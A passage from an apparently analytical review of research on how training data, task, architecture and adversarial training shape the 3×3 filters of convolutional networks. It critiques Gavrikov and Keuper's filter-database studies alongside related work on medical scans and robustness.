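The fractal outlier is harder to dismiss. Both networks in this category are ResNet-50s trained on FractalDB, a collection of computer-generated fractals intended to replace ImageNet in pretraining. Each has more than a million 3×3 filters, ResNet-50 is among the most common designs in the filter database, and the category has less degeneration than average.

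Even so, the fractal filters vary in an unusual way. When Gavrikov and Keuper computed components from these two networks alone, the first component explained 53% of the variance and the second 13%, compared with 40% and 18% for the whole database. By the entropy formula, the fractal filters amount to about 4.8 equally common patterns, and the whole database to about 6.0. Part of this gap comes from the difference in pool size, since 647 networks will be more varied than two. The fractal filters' coefficients in the shared components were spread very widely along the first component, and the spread did not shrink towards the last components as it tends to in other categories. The researchers suggest that the shared components may be a poor fit for these filters.

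This is the best sign in the survey that training images can change the distribution of filters. However, it comes from only two networks, and it would be fairer to compare them with ResNet-50s trained on photographs than with all the other networks.

Gavrikov and Keuper also cite the success of pretraining on fractals to support their view that any sufficiently large and varied dataset is suitable. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from similar filters. If networks pretrained on fractals transfer well despite their unusual filter distribution, good transfer doesn't require a similar distribution.

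### Are oversized networks to blame?

Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the shifts they found to degenerate layers, which they say arise when a network is too large for its data. If a task needs only some of a network's filters, the rest may shrink towards zero or become copies of each other. That alone can produce a large D, as in the earlier example of a spike at zero.

To study this, they deliberately trained 89 networks that were too large for their tasks. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and the two handwriting datasets, and the designs included AlexNet, VGG, DenseNet, MobileNetV2 and several sizes of ResNet. The extra size was of little use. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 classified 94.8% of the validation images correctly, while ResNet-152, with more than four times as many filters, classified 93.5% correctly. On MNIST, the figures were 99.7% and 99.6%.

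The researchers then compared the CIFAR networks with all the ImageNet classifiers in the database, layer by layer:

- The CIFAR networks had significantly more near-zero filters on average, and the share grew with depth. It was highest for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet classifiers had some near-zero filters too, although the researchers don't consider most of them oversized.
- Layer entropy fell with depth in every group, but faster in the CIFAR networks, and fastest for CIFAR-10. In some of their deeper layers it came close to zero, which means that nearly all the filters were the same pattern at different strengths.

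The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is the most informative. Both contain 60,000 small photographs of the same size, and the researchers used the same network designs and training settings for both. CIFAR-100 is harder because it has ten times as many classes, and the networks trained on it had fewer degenerate filters. So task difficulty seems to affect how many filters a network uses, even when the images are similar.

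The comparison with ImageNet is less clean because those networks came from many sources and had different training recipes. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, is one setting that matters here. Gavrikov and Keuper set it to 0.01 for their own networks, a hundred times the usual value for ResNets on ImageNet. Strong weight decay tends to push little-used filters to zero, so it may have caused some of the sparsity in the CIFAR networks. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the sparsity results from regularisation, a family of techniques that includes weight decay.

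Even if oversized networks explain most of the shifts, unused filters still reflect the training data. They suggest that the data were easy for the network, but they don't show whether the images were of digits or lungs.

### What happened without the degenerate layers

If degeneration caused most of the shifts, groups with more degenerate layers should have larger average shifts. But Gavrikov and Keuper found no clear link of this kind when they excluded degenerate layers. They report the details in their supplement and mention the result in the main text only among the limitations.

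The thresholds may be the problem, as the researchers suspect. They based the limits for low entropy and sparsity on averages in their own database. A layer was excluded only if it failed both tests, so one with 60% near-zero filters and an entropy of 0.55 would have been kept. A real correlation could also be hard to see with so few categories. It is equally possible that degeneration isn't the main cause. The fractal networks fit that explanation better, because they combine an unusual distribution with little degeneration.

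Gavrikov and Keuper note that raising the lower limit for entropy makes the remaining distributions more similar. This doesn't show what causes the shifts, because the same result would be expected whatever the cause. A higher limit discards every layer with only a few patterns and keeps those whose filters are spread widely over the components, so a high enough limit would make almost any two groups look alike.

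On a conference poster about the survey, Gavrikov and Keuper state without qualification that filter distributions are mostly independent of the visual category, degeneration aside, but their check doesn't justify that much confidence.

### How much the comparison can support

In most of the smaller categories, the kind of image overlaps with the architecture or the task. Both astronomy networks are discriminators, and the two depth networks are the only ones in the database that estimate depth. If either category had stood out, we couldn't have told whether the images or the task were responsible. An effect of the images could also cancel an effect of the task and leave only a small shift. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge this overlap between tasks and categories, as well as the database's bias towards classifiers and natural images.

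Three of the four seismic networks started from ImageNet weights and were then fine-tuned on seismic data. Fine-tuning often changes weights only modestly, so any resemblance between these networks and photograph networks may come from the pretraining.

Large networks also dominate the pools, because every filter counts equally. The smallest network in the list has 128 filters of size 3×3 and the largest has 46,075,952. Thirteen very wide networks, all trained on CIFAR to resist adversarial changes to images, contribute about 401 million filters, or 27% of the database. All thirteen are in the natural category, so the "natural" distribution largely reflects a few robust CIFAR networks, and adversarial training itself affects filters. Giving each network equal weight would prevent large networks from dominating.

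The researchers write that filters "do not significantly" differ between visual categories, but they report no significance test in either version of the survey. They seem to mean only that the shifts are small. A standard test on individual filters would not help, for the reasons given earlier. The relevant sample size is the number of networks, which is one for plants and two for fractals.

The sounder test described earlier, which reassigns whole networks to groups, could be run on some of the data. The database contains at least ten ResNet-50s trained on photographs. One could combine ten of these with the two fractal networks, compute D between the fractal pair and the other ten, and repeat this for the 65 other ways to choose two networks from the twelve. If the fractal pair gave the largest shift, the p-value would be 1/66, or about 0.015. That would be reasonable evidence that training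 on fractals rather than photographs changes ResNet-50 filters, provided the two groups had similar training recipes. A test would be much less informative for plants, which have only one network and no obvious match for its training recipe.

The survey makes it plausible that any effect of the kind of image on the filters is smaller than the effect of the architecture, at least for large networks trained on varied data. It does not establish that filters are the same for all kinds of images.

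### One architecture, several kinds of images

A better approach is to keep the architecture fixed and change only the images. *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* comes closer to this by comparing UNets, a popular architecture for segmentation, trained on different kinds of images. The filters of a UNet trained on cars differed only slightly from those of UNets trained on medical scans, but the filters of one trained on seismic data differed strikingly.

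The seismic result is weaker evidence for an effect of the images than it looks, because the network designs also differed somewhat. Judging by its name, the only seismic UNet in the database is a hybrid of a UNet and a ResNet variant. It has 2,760,704 filters of size 3×3, while the car network has 1,917,120. It is also the only seismic network not listed as pretrained on ImageNet. The images, the architecture or both could have produced the shift. Gavrikov and Keuper expect that the differences between medical and other networks might vanish in a comparison with more networks.

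A 2025 study uses a different measure. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, average all the filters in a layer into one mean filter and calculate how symmetric it is. They scale the mean filter K to length 1, apply the seven rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself (leaving out the one that changes nothing), and measure the distance between the original and each result:

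S(K) = 1 − (1/14) × (sum of the seven distances)

A round blob scores 1 because every operation leaves it unchanged. The vertical-edge filter from the first example scores about 0.31. Reflecting it top to bottom leaves it unchanged, so the distance is 0. A half turn and a left-to-right reflection each reverse its signs, giving a distance of 2. The other four operations each turn it into a horizontal-edge filter, giving a distance of √2.

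Alsallakh and colleagues applied this measure to VGG-16, a network without shortcut connections, and found that the result varied with the dataset and the task. Mean filters were fairly asymmetric in a version trained to count heads in a picture, but highly symmetric, except in a few layers, in one trained to read house numbers in street photographs. Symmetry was consistently high in networks that classify images from ImageNet, CIFAR or Places365, a collection of scenes. It was also high, except in the first layer, in a VGG-type network trained on AudioSet, a collection of sounds.

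The images alone may not explain these differences. Counting heads is a different task from classification. Alsallakh and colleagues also found that randomly flipping training images from left to right makes the mean filters more symmetric. They suggest that symmetry helps when an image keeps its label after rotation, as a photograph of a dog does. The house numbers don't fit this explanation well, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Averaging over a layer also hides most of the variety among its filters, because a layer with equal numbers of left-facing and right-facing edge detectors can have a perfectly symmetric mean.

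The same study shows that image size can also change filters. In ResNet-18, symmetry drops sharply in certain layers that move their filters two pixels at a time. With images 224 pixels wide, these filters overlap the border of zeros at the top and left but never at the bottom and right, and training adapts the weights to this imbalance. In ResNet-50, training on images 225 pixels wide reduces the asymmetry. A researcher comparing X-ray and photograph networks with different image sizes could mistake an effect like this for an effect of the subject matter.

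Torralba and Weiss trained much simpler networks contrastively. These networks learned filters with regular stripes even on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits whose statistics depend strongly on position in the image, unlike those of a typical photo collection.

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) compare the weights of entire layers, including how the layers mix channels. They took five ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pet photographs and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. For each layer, they computed the main directions in which the weights vary across all five networks, then rebuilt each network using only those directions. If the networks had little in common, rebuilding them from a small set of shared directions should have made them perform poorly.

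| Training data | Original accuracy | After rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.86% | 77.89% |
| EuroSAT | 98.96% | 98.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.35% | 95.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.82% | 81.49% |
| Pets | 93.48% | 83.81% |

The satellite network lost the least, 0.13 percentage points, and the pet network lost the most, nearly 10, although pet photographs look far more like ImageNet images than satellite images do. Visual similarity to the other datasets is therefore a poor predictor of how well the shared directions suited a network. Task difficulty may be a better predictor, since distinguishing dozens of breeds probably depends on finer details of the weights than distinguishing forests from motorways.

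These five networks are weak evidence for a common structure, because some were fine-tuned from pretrained networks and each helped determine the directions used to rebuild it. In a stricter test with nine ResNet-50s that Kaushik and colleagues trained from scratch on different datasets, average accuracy on unseen tasks fell from 81.00% to 77.91%. This suggests that networks trained on different images have much in common, but their filters may still be distributed differently, because two networks can use the same directions in very different amounts.

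None of these studies trains one architecture from scratch on many kinds of images, several times each, and compares the resulting 3×3 filters. But Gavrikov and Keuper's database already contains much of what such a study would need. Of the 89 oversized networks, 85 come from 17 designs that the researchers trained on all five small datasets. One could compute D between a ResNet-18 trained on clothes and a ResNet-18 trained on Japanese characters, repeat this for the other 16 designs, and check whether the same pairs of datasets always give a large D. The CIFAR networks would need separate treatment, because only they were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. Most of the networks would also need retraining with several seeds, to show how much of each shift is due to chance.

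## Do networks trained on medical scans learn different filters?

The medical networks stood out in Gavrikov and Keuper's survey because their coefficient distributions had spikes, which the researchers later traced mainly to one unusual design. The better evidence that scans produce different filters comes from the first layer, whose filters are often larger than 3×3 and so fall outside the survey.

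### Tracing the spikes

Gavrikov and Keuper first suspected that the spikes came from low numerical precision, because weights stored with fewer digits can take fewer values. They therefore tested 16-bit training, which produced no unusual shift. Their follow-up, *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?*, examines the 16 medical networks individually.

| Networks | Training images | 3×3 filters in each | Coefficient distributions |
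|---|---|---|---|
| 3 CompNets | Brain MRI | 1,842,688 | Tall spikes on every component |
| 3 LungMask UNets | Lung CT | 3,137,600 | No marked spikes |
| 1 standalone UNet | Brain MRI | 784,480 | No marked spikes |
| 7 DenseNet-121s | Chest X-rays | 237,568 | Mostly smooth, with one exception |
| 1 ResNet-50 | Chest X-rays, 512 pixels wide | 1,257,472 | Spike at zero on every component |
| 1 ResNet-101 autoencoder | Chest X-rays | 1,728,000 | No marked spikes |

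CompNet outlines the brain in MRI scans. Its encoder feeds two parallel branches, one that marks the brain and one that handles everything else. Their combined output goes through an autoencoder, which compresses and then reconstructs it. The two-valued filters mentioned earlier appear in some of CompNet's layers and cause the spikes. The filters in its other layers look much more ordinary.

CompNet had a large influence on the pooled distributions because it has so many filters. By the survey's counts, two CompNets supply 82% of the filters in the MRI group. The third CompNet is in the survey's CT group, although it was also built for brain MRI, and it supplies 16% of the filters there. The other CT networks, the LungMask UNets, have no marked spikes, so the conspicuous spikes in the CT group seem to come from a misfiled MRI network.

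Nobody has explained the two-valued filters. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect they come from the autoencoder, because the filters appear in later layers, but the code was too convoluted for them to confirm this. Even if they are right, it is unclear why training would produce only two values, since it normally adjusts each weight by a slightly different amount.

The design can't be the whole explanation either. The three CompNets use views of the brain from different directions, and the one that uses views from above or below has fewer two-valued layers. With only one network per direction, this difference could be due to the images or to chance. The follow-up also has no CompNet trained on anything other than brains, so it doesn't directly test whether the design is responsible.

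The standalone UNet is the best evidence against attributing the differences to the scans. It was also trained to segment brain MRI, yet its coefficients resemble those of the LungMask UNets, which were trained on lung CT scans and have four times as many filters. In this small sample, two UNets trained on different organs and types of scanner are more alike than two different designs trained on brain MRI.

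### The chest X-ray networks

All nine X-ray networks come from TorchXRayVision, a software library of chest X-ray datasets and models. Seven are DenseNet-121s, a design in which layers pass their outputs to many later layers, not just the next. The DenseNets trained on three large collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH) have smooth filter distributions, similar to that of a DenseNet trained on all the library's datasets. The exception is the DenseNet trained on data from the RSNA Pneumonia Challenge, a public competition. Its filters cluster heavily around certain coefficients.

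The RSNA challenge reused X-rays from the NIH collection and added expert labels for possible pneumonia, so the images are an unlikely cause. The new labels, the amount of data or the training run could each be responsible. The challenge is also a narrow task, which may leave more of the network unused, much as CIFAR-10 leaves more filters unused than CIFAR-100. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that oversized networks may account for the remaining shifts, but they did not test this here.

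The ResNet-50 is stranger, since only about 12,900 of its filters, or 1%, are not near zero. It was also trained on images 512 pixels wide, while the library's other networks use 256. If the follow-up rescaled filters in the same way as the survey, most of the other filters must be exactly zero, because rescaling would have enlarged any that were just small. Gavrikov and Keuper had no access to the training data and could not check whether the network works properly. If it does, a far smaller network might do the same job.

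One of the DenseNets was trained on the same combination of datasets and has a smooth distribution, so the subject of the images can't explain this result. The cause is more likely to be the resolution, the architecture or a fault in training. The affected network alone supplies 27% of the filters in the X-ray group, enough to put a large spike at zero in the pooled distribution.

### The same designs on other images

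Gavrikov and Keuper also compared medical networks with similarly designed networks trained on other images. The seismic network was the striking exception among the UNets, but it is a hybrid with a different design. Its size probably doesn't explain the shift, because it falls between the medical UNets in size, and those resemble each other despite a fourfold range. Judging by its name, the hybrid has shortcut connections and an extra step that strengthens or weakens whole channels, and either could affect the filters. The images could also affect them, since they consist largely of roughly parallel bands of rock. Training the hybrid on cars or scans would help to separate these explanations.

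The DenseNet comparison is cleaner, because the X-ray and ImageNet versions have the same number of 3×3 filters. The ImageNet version's filters differed slightly from those of the X-ray networks. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that ImageNet is much larger and has a thousand classes, so training on it may use more of the network's capacity. The network trained on RSNA chest X-rays differed more from the other X-ray networks than the ImageNet version did.

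This is good evidence for Gavrikov and Keuper's conclusion that medical networks do not learn fundamentally different filters, at least for 3×3 filters in DenseNets. It is weaker evidence for medical imaging in general, because the 16 networks come from only four projects, and networks from one project tend to share code and training settings. As in the survey, Gavrikov and Keuper report no significance test, and they say that a larger sample is needed.

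The comparison also leaves out the first layer of eight of the nine X-ray networks. These eight use DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, which both begin with a layer of 7×7 filters, and the survey did not collect filters of that size.

### First-layer filters

Researchers had noticed unusual first layers in medical networks years before the survey. Roth, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Anatomy-Specific Classification of Medical Images Using Deep Convolutional Nets*, trained a network to recognise which of five body regions a CT slice showed. They started with 4,298 images and expanded the set to about 128,000 by shifting, rotating and distorting them. The first-layer filters responded to gradual changes in brightness, not fine detail.

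Roth and colleagues attributed this to the task, since broad contrasts are enough to tell a neck from a pelvis. They compared the filters with those of their own earlier networks for finding lymph nodes and spinal metastases, which had a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. Those networks were also trained on medical images, so the difference is evidence that the task matters, not that scans as such produce coarse filters. However, they compared the filters only by eye, and distorting the images may have blurred some fine detail.

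*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared first-layer filters before and after training on photographs of the retina. The study used a ResNet-50 and a much smaller network with four convolutional layers, starting each from random weights in some runs and from ImageNet weights in others. Networks trained on everyday photographs usually learn Gabor filters, which are patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. The small network learned none when it started from random weights, and when it started from ImageNet weights, training erased some of the Gabor filters it already had.

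That suggests Gabor filters are less useful for retinal images than for everyday photographs. Resolution may also play a part. The retinal images were 587 pixels wide, so a 7×7 filter covered only a tiny area, where brightness may change too gradually to form a sharp edge.

The ResNet-50's first-layer filters, by contrast, hardly changed during training. Filters that started random still looked largely random afterwards, and Gabor filters remained Gabor filters. Raghu and colleagues confirmed this with canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely weighted sums of one layer's outputs can match weighted sums of another's. Two ResNet-50s trained from the same ImageNet weights had a first-layer similarity of 0.865, compared with 0.647 for two trained from different random weights. In the small network the gap was about half as large, with similarities of 0.825 and 0.723.

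This seriously complicates comparisons of filters, because the first layer of a large medical network may reflect its starting weights more than the scans. The layer may look like that of a photograph network simply because the network started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuning left the layer unchanged. It may also look unusual because it started from random weights that training left unchanged.

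Differences between first layers are easier to interpret if architecture has little effect on those layers, as seems to be the case for photographs. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) shows that networks with different architectures learn very similar first layers from ImageNet. It also reports that freezing the first layer at its initial values barely changes the accuracy of deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10, so first layers can differ without much effect on accuracy.

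*Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of first-layer filters learned from medical images and photographs. It compares two published ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet, a radiology collection of similar size. The ImageNet filters looked more like Gabor filters, and the radiology filters were fuzzier. Juodelyte and colleagues had expected this, since radiology images often have fewer sharp edges and right angles.

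By canonical correlation analysis, the early layers of the two networks were only about as similar as those of two untrained networks. Fine-tuning both networks on the same knee scans made the networks less alike overall, yet they then tended to make the same mistakes. Juodelyte and colleagues take the shared mistakes as further evidence that the source of the pretraining images may not matter much, even though the networks process images differently.

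These results are compatible with those of Gavrikov and Keuper. Two networks can have similar distributions of 3×3 filters and still produce different outputs in each layer, because they connect the filters differently and may have different first layers. But the cause of the fuzzy filters is uncertain. RadImageNet also differs from ImageNet in colour, number of classes and variety, since its images come from a limited number of patients. Shorter training or weaker weight decay can also make filters look noisy. With only one network per dataset, it is also unclear how much the filters would differ between two training runs on the same data.

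### Comparisons from 2026

More recent studies compare what networks compute from scans and photographs, rather than the shapes of individual filters. In *MANEKKO*, Vaish, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) trained networks for three-dimensional scans to reproduce the outputs of photograph-trained networks on individual slices. On 15 segmentation datasets, these networks matched or outperformed the others tested, with about an eighth as many weights as the larger ones. Patterns learned from photographs evidently capture much of what matters in scans, though this doesn't show that a network trained only on scans would learn the same patterns.

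Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, studied diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually removing noise. These models don't slide small filters across an image, so the results apply to convolutional networks only by analogy. The researchers trained one model on RadImageNet with some ImageNet photographs mixed in, then compared its internal responses to the two kinds of image. In the first 17 of its 24 blocks, the similarity was at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical. In most of the later blocks, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.50. Because a single model uses the same weights for both kinds of image, its responses are probably more alike than those of two separately trained models would be.

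The study also casts doubt on an influential result from *Transfusion*. Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights for each layer of a ResNet-50, matching only the mean and variance of the ImageNet weights. This destroyed every learned pattern, but the network still learned medical tasks considerably faster than from an ordinary random start. Shuffling the ImageNet weights worked about equally well. Part of the benefit of pretraining therefore came from the scale of the weights, which D does not measure because it rescales every filter.

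Georgiou and colleagues tried the same method on their transformers, and it made the results worse. They scored the generated scans by distance from real ones, so lower is better. One model scored 41.27 from an ordinary random start, 62.64 with matched means and variances, and 32.34 with the actual ImageNet weights. The two studies measured different things, since Raghu and colleagues used classifiers and were mainly interested in training speed. But copying the scale of the weights clearly doesn't help every kind of network.

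Georgiou and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on scans and then restored its blocks, one at a time, to their original ImageNet weights. The first block had changed less than the deeper ones, yet restoring it worsened the score by far the most, by about 170 points. The pattern was similar when they corrected for mismatches in signal strength between blocks. If convolutional networks behave the same way, a network trained on photographs and one trained on medical scans could have nearly identical filters and still not be interchangeable.

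## Do the task and training for robustness change the filters?

In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper sorted their 647 networks into eleven tasks, such as naming the objects in a photograph or outlining them, and found similar filters in most tasks. Adversarial training, which aims to make a network withstand small malicious changes to its input, had a clearer effect on the filters, at least on small datasets.

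### Filters by task

Classifiers, segmentation networks, object detectors and GAN generators all had similar coefficient distributions. Detectors, generators and depth-estimation networks had the smallest average shifts from the other tasks. Classifiers had slightly larger shifts, which Gavrikov and Keuper attribute to the classifiers' many degenerate layers.

The researchers don't find the similarity surprising, because most networks for other tasks contain a classification backbone. This is a network designed for classification, to which developers add layers that turn its output into outlines or boxes. Developers also commonly start the backbone from a trained classifier's weights. The detector DETR, for example, has 1,257,472 filters of size 3×3, exactly as many as a ResNet-50, because its backbone is a ResNet-50 and the rest is a transformer with no such filters. Its developers started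 the backbone from ImageNet weights, so DETR's filters are those of an ImageNet classifier after some further training. Their resemblance to classifier filters comes partly from those starting weights, so it is poor evidence of what training on detection alone would produce.

The survey's list of networks can't show how common this is, because the pretraining field is blank for nearly all detectors and segmentation networks. The four YOLOv5 detectors in the list would make a fairer comparison, since their developers trained them from random weights.

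The survey's best evidence that the task matters little comes from the generators. Of the 24 in the list, 18 are CycleGANs, which turn horses into zebras or photographs into Monet-style paintings. They contain no classifier and start from random weights, so they can't have inherited their filters from a classifier, yet those filters have much the same distribution as classifiers' filters.

### Why do discriminators look random?

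GAN discriminators had the most unusual filters. Their coefficients followed nearly the same bell curve on every component, as the coefficients of random weights do. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that this happens because, as training succeeds, the generated images become so realistic that the discriminator can no longer distinguish them from real ones.

This explanation seems incomplete. A discriminator that fails at the end of training must have worked to some extent earlier, or the generator would have learned nothing from it. There is no obvious reason for useful filters to turn back into noise when the discriminator starts to fail. Perhaps its filters stayed close to their random starting patterns, and training mainly changed how strongly each one affected the network's output.

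The cause could also be the networks' design. Five of the survey's seven discriminators are Progressive GANs or close relatives, and these five, with about 2.1 million filters each, supply 96% of the group's filters. Progressive GANs draw their starting weights from a standard normal distribution and rescale them while the network runs, which might leave more of the initial noise in the stored weights. If so, the filters in Progressive GAN generators should look random too. The published distributions don't show whether they do, because CycleGANs supply about 65% of the generator group's filters. Each Progressive GAN generator would be easy to compare with its discriminator, because the two have almost exactly the same number of filters and are trained together on the same images.

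One could test the confusion hypothesis by saving a discriminator's filters throughout training and recording how often it correctly tells real images from generated ones. If confusion is the cause, the filters should develop structure while the discriminator is accurate and lose it as accuracy falls towards 50%. If one then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator, it should learn to tell the images apart again and regain structured filters. If the filters look random at every stage, confusion isn't the cause.

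### Two versions, two conclusions

In the 2021 version of the survey, Gavrikov and Keuper wrote that shifts between tasks were larger than those within architecture families or between layers, "even when related architectures and the same data is used". But a year later they called shifts "mostly independent" of the task.

Both versions found the same core of similar tasks, so the outliers probably account for much of the change. In 2021 the outliers were discriminators, face detection and super-resolution (enlarging images while adding plausible detail). The super-resolution group contained only one network, and the researchers suspected that an unusual step, which rearranges channels into a larger image, had affected its filters. This is apparently the network with 6,432 filters in the 2022 list. By then the group also included three much larger networks with about 5.6 million filters between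 them, so the original network supplied only 0.1% of the group's filters. Its filters could be as unusual as before without visibly affecting the group's combined distribution.

In the 2022 list, three of the four networks in the face-detection group estimate age or gender, and the only face detector supplies 0.2% of the group's filters.

The share of networks that were ImageNet classifiers meanwhile fell from 68% to 55%. Values of D also can't be compared between the two versions, so the change of conclusion is weak evidence that tasks matter less than the researchers first thought. The change could easily result from which networks they added and how they labelled them.

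### Differences by depth

Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network into ten equal stretches of depth and, one stretch at a time, compared the filters of pairs of networks trained for the same task. Classifiers differed most in the first and last tenths, which led the researchers to question the usual advice to freeze early layers. Segmentation networks differed most in their deep layers. Object detectors differed mainly in the first tenth, and the face-detection group mainly in the first four tenths.

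Weights inherited from trained classifiers may explain the segmentation result. Eleven of the 28 segmentation networks come from a single project that builds on ResNets and a variant called ResNeSt. If two networks start from the same trained classifier, their early layers stay similar, while the layers added at the end start from random weights and learn only from the new task.

Some of the variation in early layers is probably sampling noise. A first layer that turns a colour image into 64 channels has only 192 filters. By the formula given earlier for the average effect of chance, two such layers would differ by 69 × 2/192 ≈ 0.72 even if their filters came from the same source. The approximation is very rough with so few filters per bin, but the same formula gives a far smaller value, about 0.0005, for a late layer with 512 channels in and out. In the 2021 version, Gavrikov and Keuper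 named too few filters as a possible cause of the extreme shifts they saw between individual layers.

This kind of noise can't explain why classifiers differ so much in the last tenth, since most designs have the most filters there. Degenerate layers are a more likely cause, because filters become sparser and more repetitive with depth.

### Training for robustness

Adversarial training allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train one architecture on one dataset with and without it. The program's search for a misleading version x′ of each training image x has a limit, ε, on how far any pixel value may change:

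maximise the network's error on x′, subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel

Typical values of ε are 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, so a pixel's brightness can change by up to eight of its 256 levels in CIFAR and up to four in ImageNet. The training images change slightly as well as the objective, but they come from the same photographs.

For *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper collected 71 robust networks with 13 architectures from RobustBench, a public ranking, which gave them 615,863,744 filters. They trained an ordinary network of each architecture for comparison. Because their ordinary ImageNet networks performed poorly, they used published ones instead. They also removed near-zero filters before computing D, so the shifts below can't come from a spike of unused filters at zero.

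| Dataset | D between robust and ordinary networks | Accuracy of ordinary networks | Accuracy of robust networks | Accuracy of robust networks under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% |

(Ordinary networks typically get almost every image wrong under such attacks.)

The filters in robust and ordinary networks had nearly the same principal components, but the variance was spread more evenly across them in robust networks. In ordinary networks, the first component alone explained 67% of the variance. The robust networks' layers also had higher entropy and fewer near-zero filters.

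They were also more orthogonal, meaning that their output channels overlapped less in what they detected. To measure this, Gavrikov and Keuper took all the filters that feed one output channel, wrote them as one long list of numbers and scaled the list to length 1. With one such list per row in a table W, a layer with c_out output channels scores

1 − (sum of the absolute entries of WWᵀ − I) / (c_out × (c_out − 1))

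where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of WWᵀ off the diagonal is the cosine of the angle between two lists. If a layer has three output channels and the three cosines are 0.6, 0 and 0, the sum is 1.2, because each pair appears twice, and the score is 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that all the lists are at right angles, and 0 means that they are all the same pattern at different strengths.

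Gavrikov and Keuper regard all three differences as signs of better filters. They suggest that the harder adversarial task uses capacity that would otherwise be wasted, and note that harder datasets have a similar effect in ordinary training.

But untrained layers also have high entropy, few near-zero filters and high orthogonality. With 512 input channels, each list has 4,608 numbers, and two random lists of that length have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. A random layer of that size would therefore score 0.99 for orthogonality, while one with 16 input channels would score about 0.93. Orthogonality in the robust networks rose almost steadily with depth, as it would in random layers that gain channels with depth. Robust networks may have more varied filters because they learned more patterns, or because they kept more of their initial randomness. Counting how many of their layers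 exceed the survey's threshold for random filters would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the difference shrinks on ImageNet

The shift is 0.55 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.01 on ImageNet. One possible reason is that ImageNet is hard enough to use most of a network's capacity even without attacks, which leaves less spare capacity for adversarial training to use. Gavrikov and Keuper offer two other reasons. The ImageNet networks had only about 2 million 3×3 filters on average, compared with 9 million for the CIFAR networks, so they had less room for degeneration. They were also less robust than the networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though the attacks on them were weaker.

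The sample is also small. Judging by the filter counts, the study included only five robust ImageNet networks, four of them ResNets of ordinary width.

The ordinary networks may also be partly responsible. The researchers trained the CIFAR ones themselves but took the ImageNet ones from other developers. In the survey, they trained their own CIFAR networks with unusually strong weight decay, which tends to make filters sparse and repetitive. If they did so again, the robust CIFAR networks would look diverse partly because the ordinary ones had poor filters. This can't be the whole explanation, because the shift was already much smaller on CIFAR-100, where the researchers also trained the ordinary networks themselves. Some robust networks also had extra training images, which none of their ordinary CIFAR counterparts had.

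A better design would train each architecture several times with and without attacks, keeping the images, weight decay and training length the same. Even so, the CIFAR-10 result is very unlikely to be due to chance, because a D of 0.55 is about a thousand times the shift from retraining a ResNet-9 with a new seed.

### The first and last layers

On both CIFAR datasets, the shift between robust and ordinary networks was largest in the last fifth of the layers and in the very first layer. On ImageNet it peaked in the eighth tenth. (The first layers of the ImageNet networks have larger filters, so the study left them out.)

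In the last layer of an ordinary WideResNet-34-10, a wide version of ResNet, most filters resembled a soft blur, while a robust network of the same design had more varied filters. In the first layer, the ordinary network's filters were the more varied, with the usual assortment of patterns, while many of the robust network's filters did little more than add up the colour channels at a single pixel. Almost all the robust networks had many of these filters, regardless of architecture.

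Gavrikov and Keuper think that such filters remove adversarial changes by thresholding. After a convolution, most networks add a constant and set negative results to zero. Suppose a filter passes on the brightness of one pixel and the layer then subtracts 0.5. A dark pixel of brightness 0.20 gives zero, even if an attacker raises it to 0.23. The change gets through for a bright pixel, because raising it from 0.80 to 0.83 raises the output from 0.30 to 0.33. A filter with negative weights and a suitable constant can remove changes in bright areas. When the researchers compared a network's responses to a picture of a cat and an attacked copy, some filters had removed the changes from the cat, and others from the foreground or background.

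*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made adversarial training popular, reported the same kind of filter several years earlier. It found that the first layer "degrades into a few thresholding filters", with only three nonzero filters. That network classified handwritten digits, which are almost entirely black and white, so a threshold in the middle removes small changes and loses almost no information. It is more surprising that networks trained on photographs learn the same kind of filter, because photographs contain many intermediate tones.

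### Do the filters cause the robustness?

Adversarial training changes a network's filters and makes the network robust, but the change in the filters may be a side effect and not the cause of the robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper note that ordinary ImageNet networks already have diverse filters with few near zero, yet have no resistance to attack, so such filters are not enough on their own. They ask whether encouraging such filters during training would still help.

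In *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) had already added a penalty for overlapping filters and reported more diverse features and better robustness. They also showed that filters can be at right angles as lists of numbers without making the convolution orthogonal, because the convolution applies each filter at many overlapping positions and one filter may still overlap with a shifted copy of another. The score that Gavrikov and Keuper used does not capture this.

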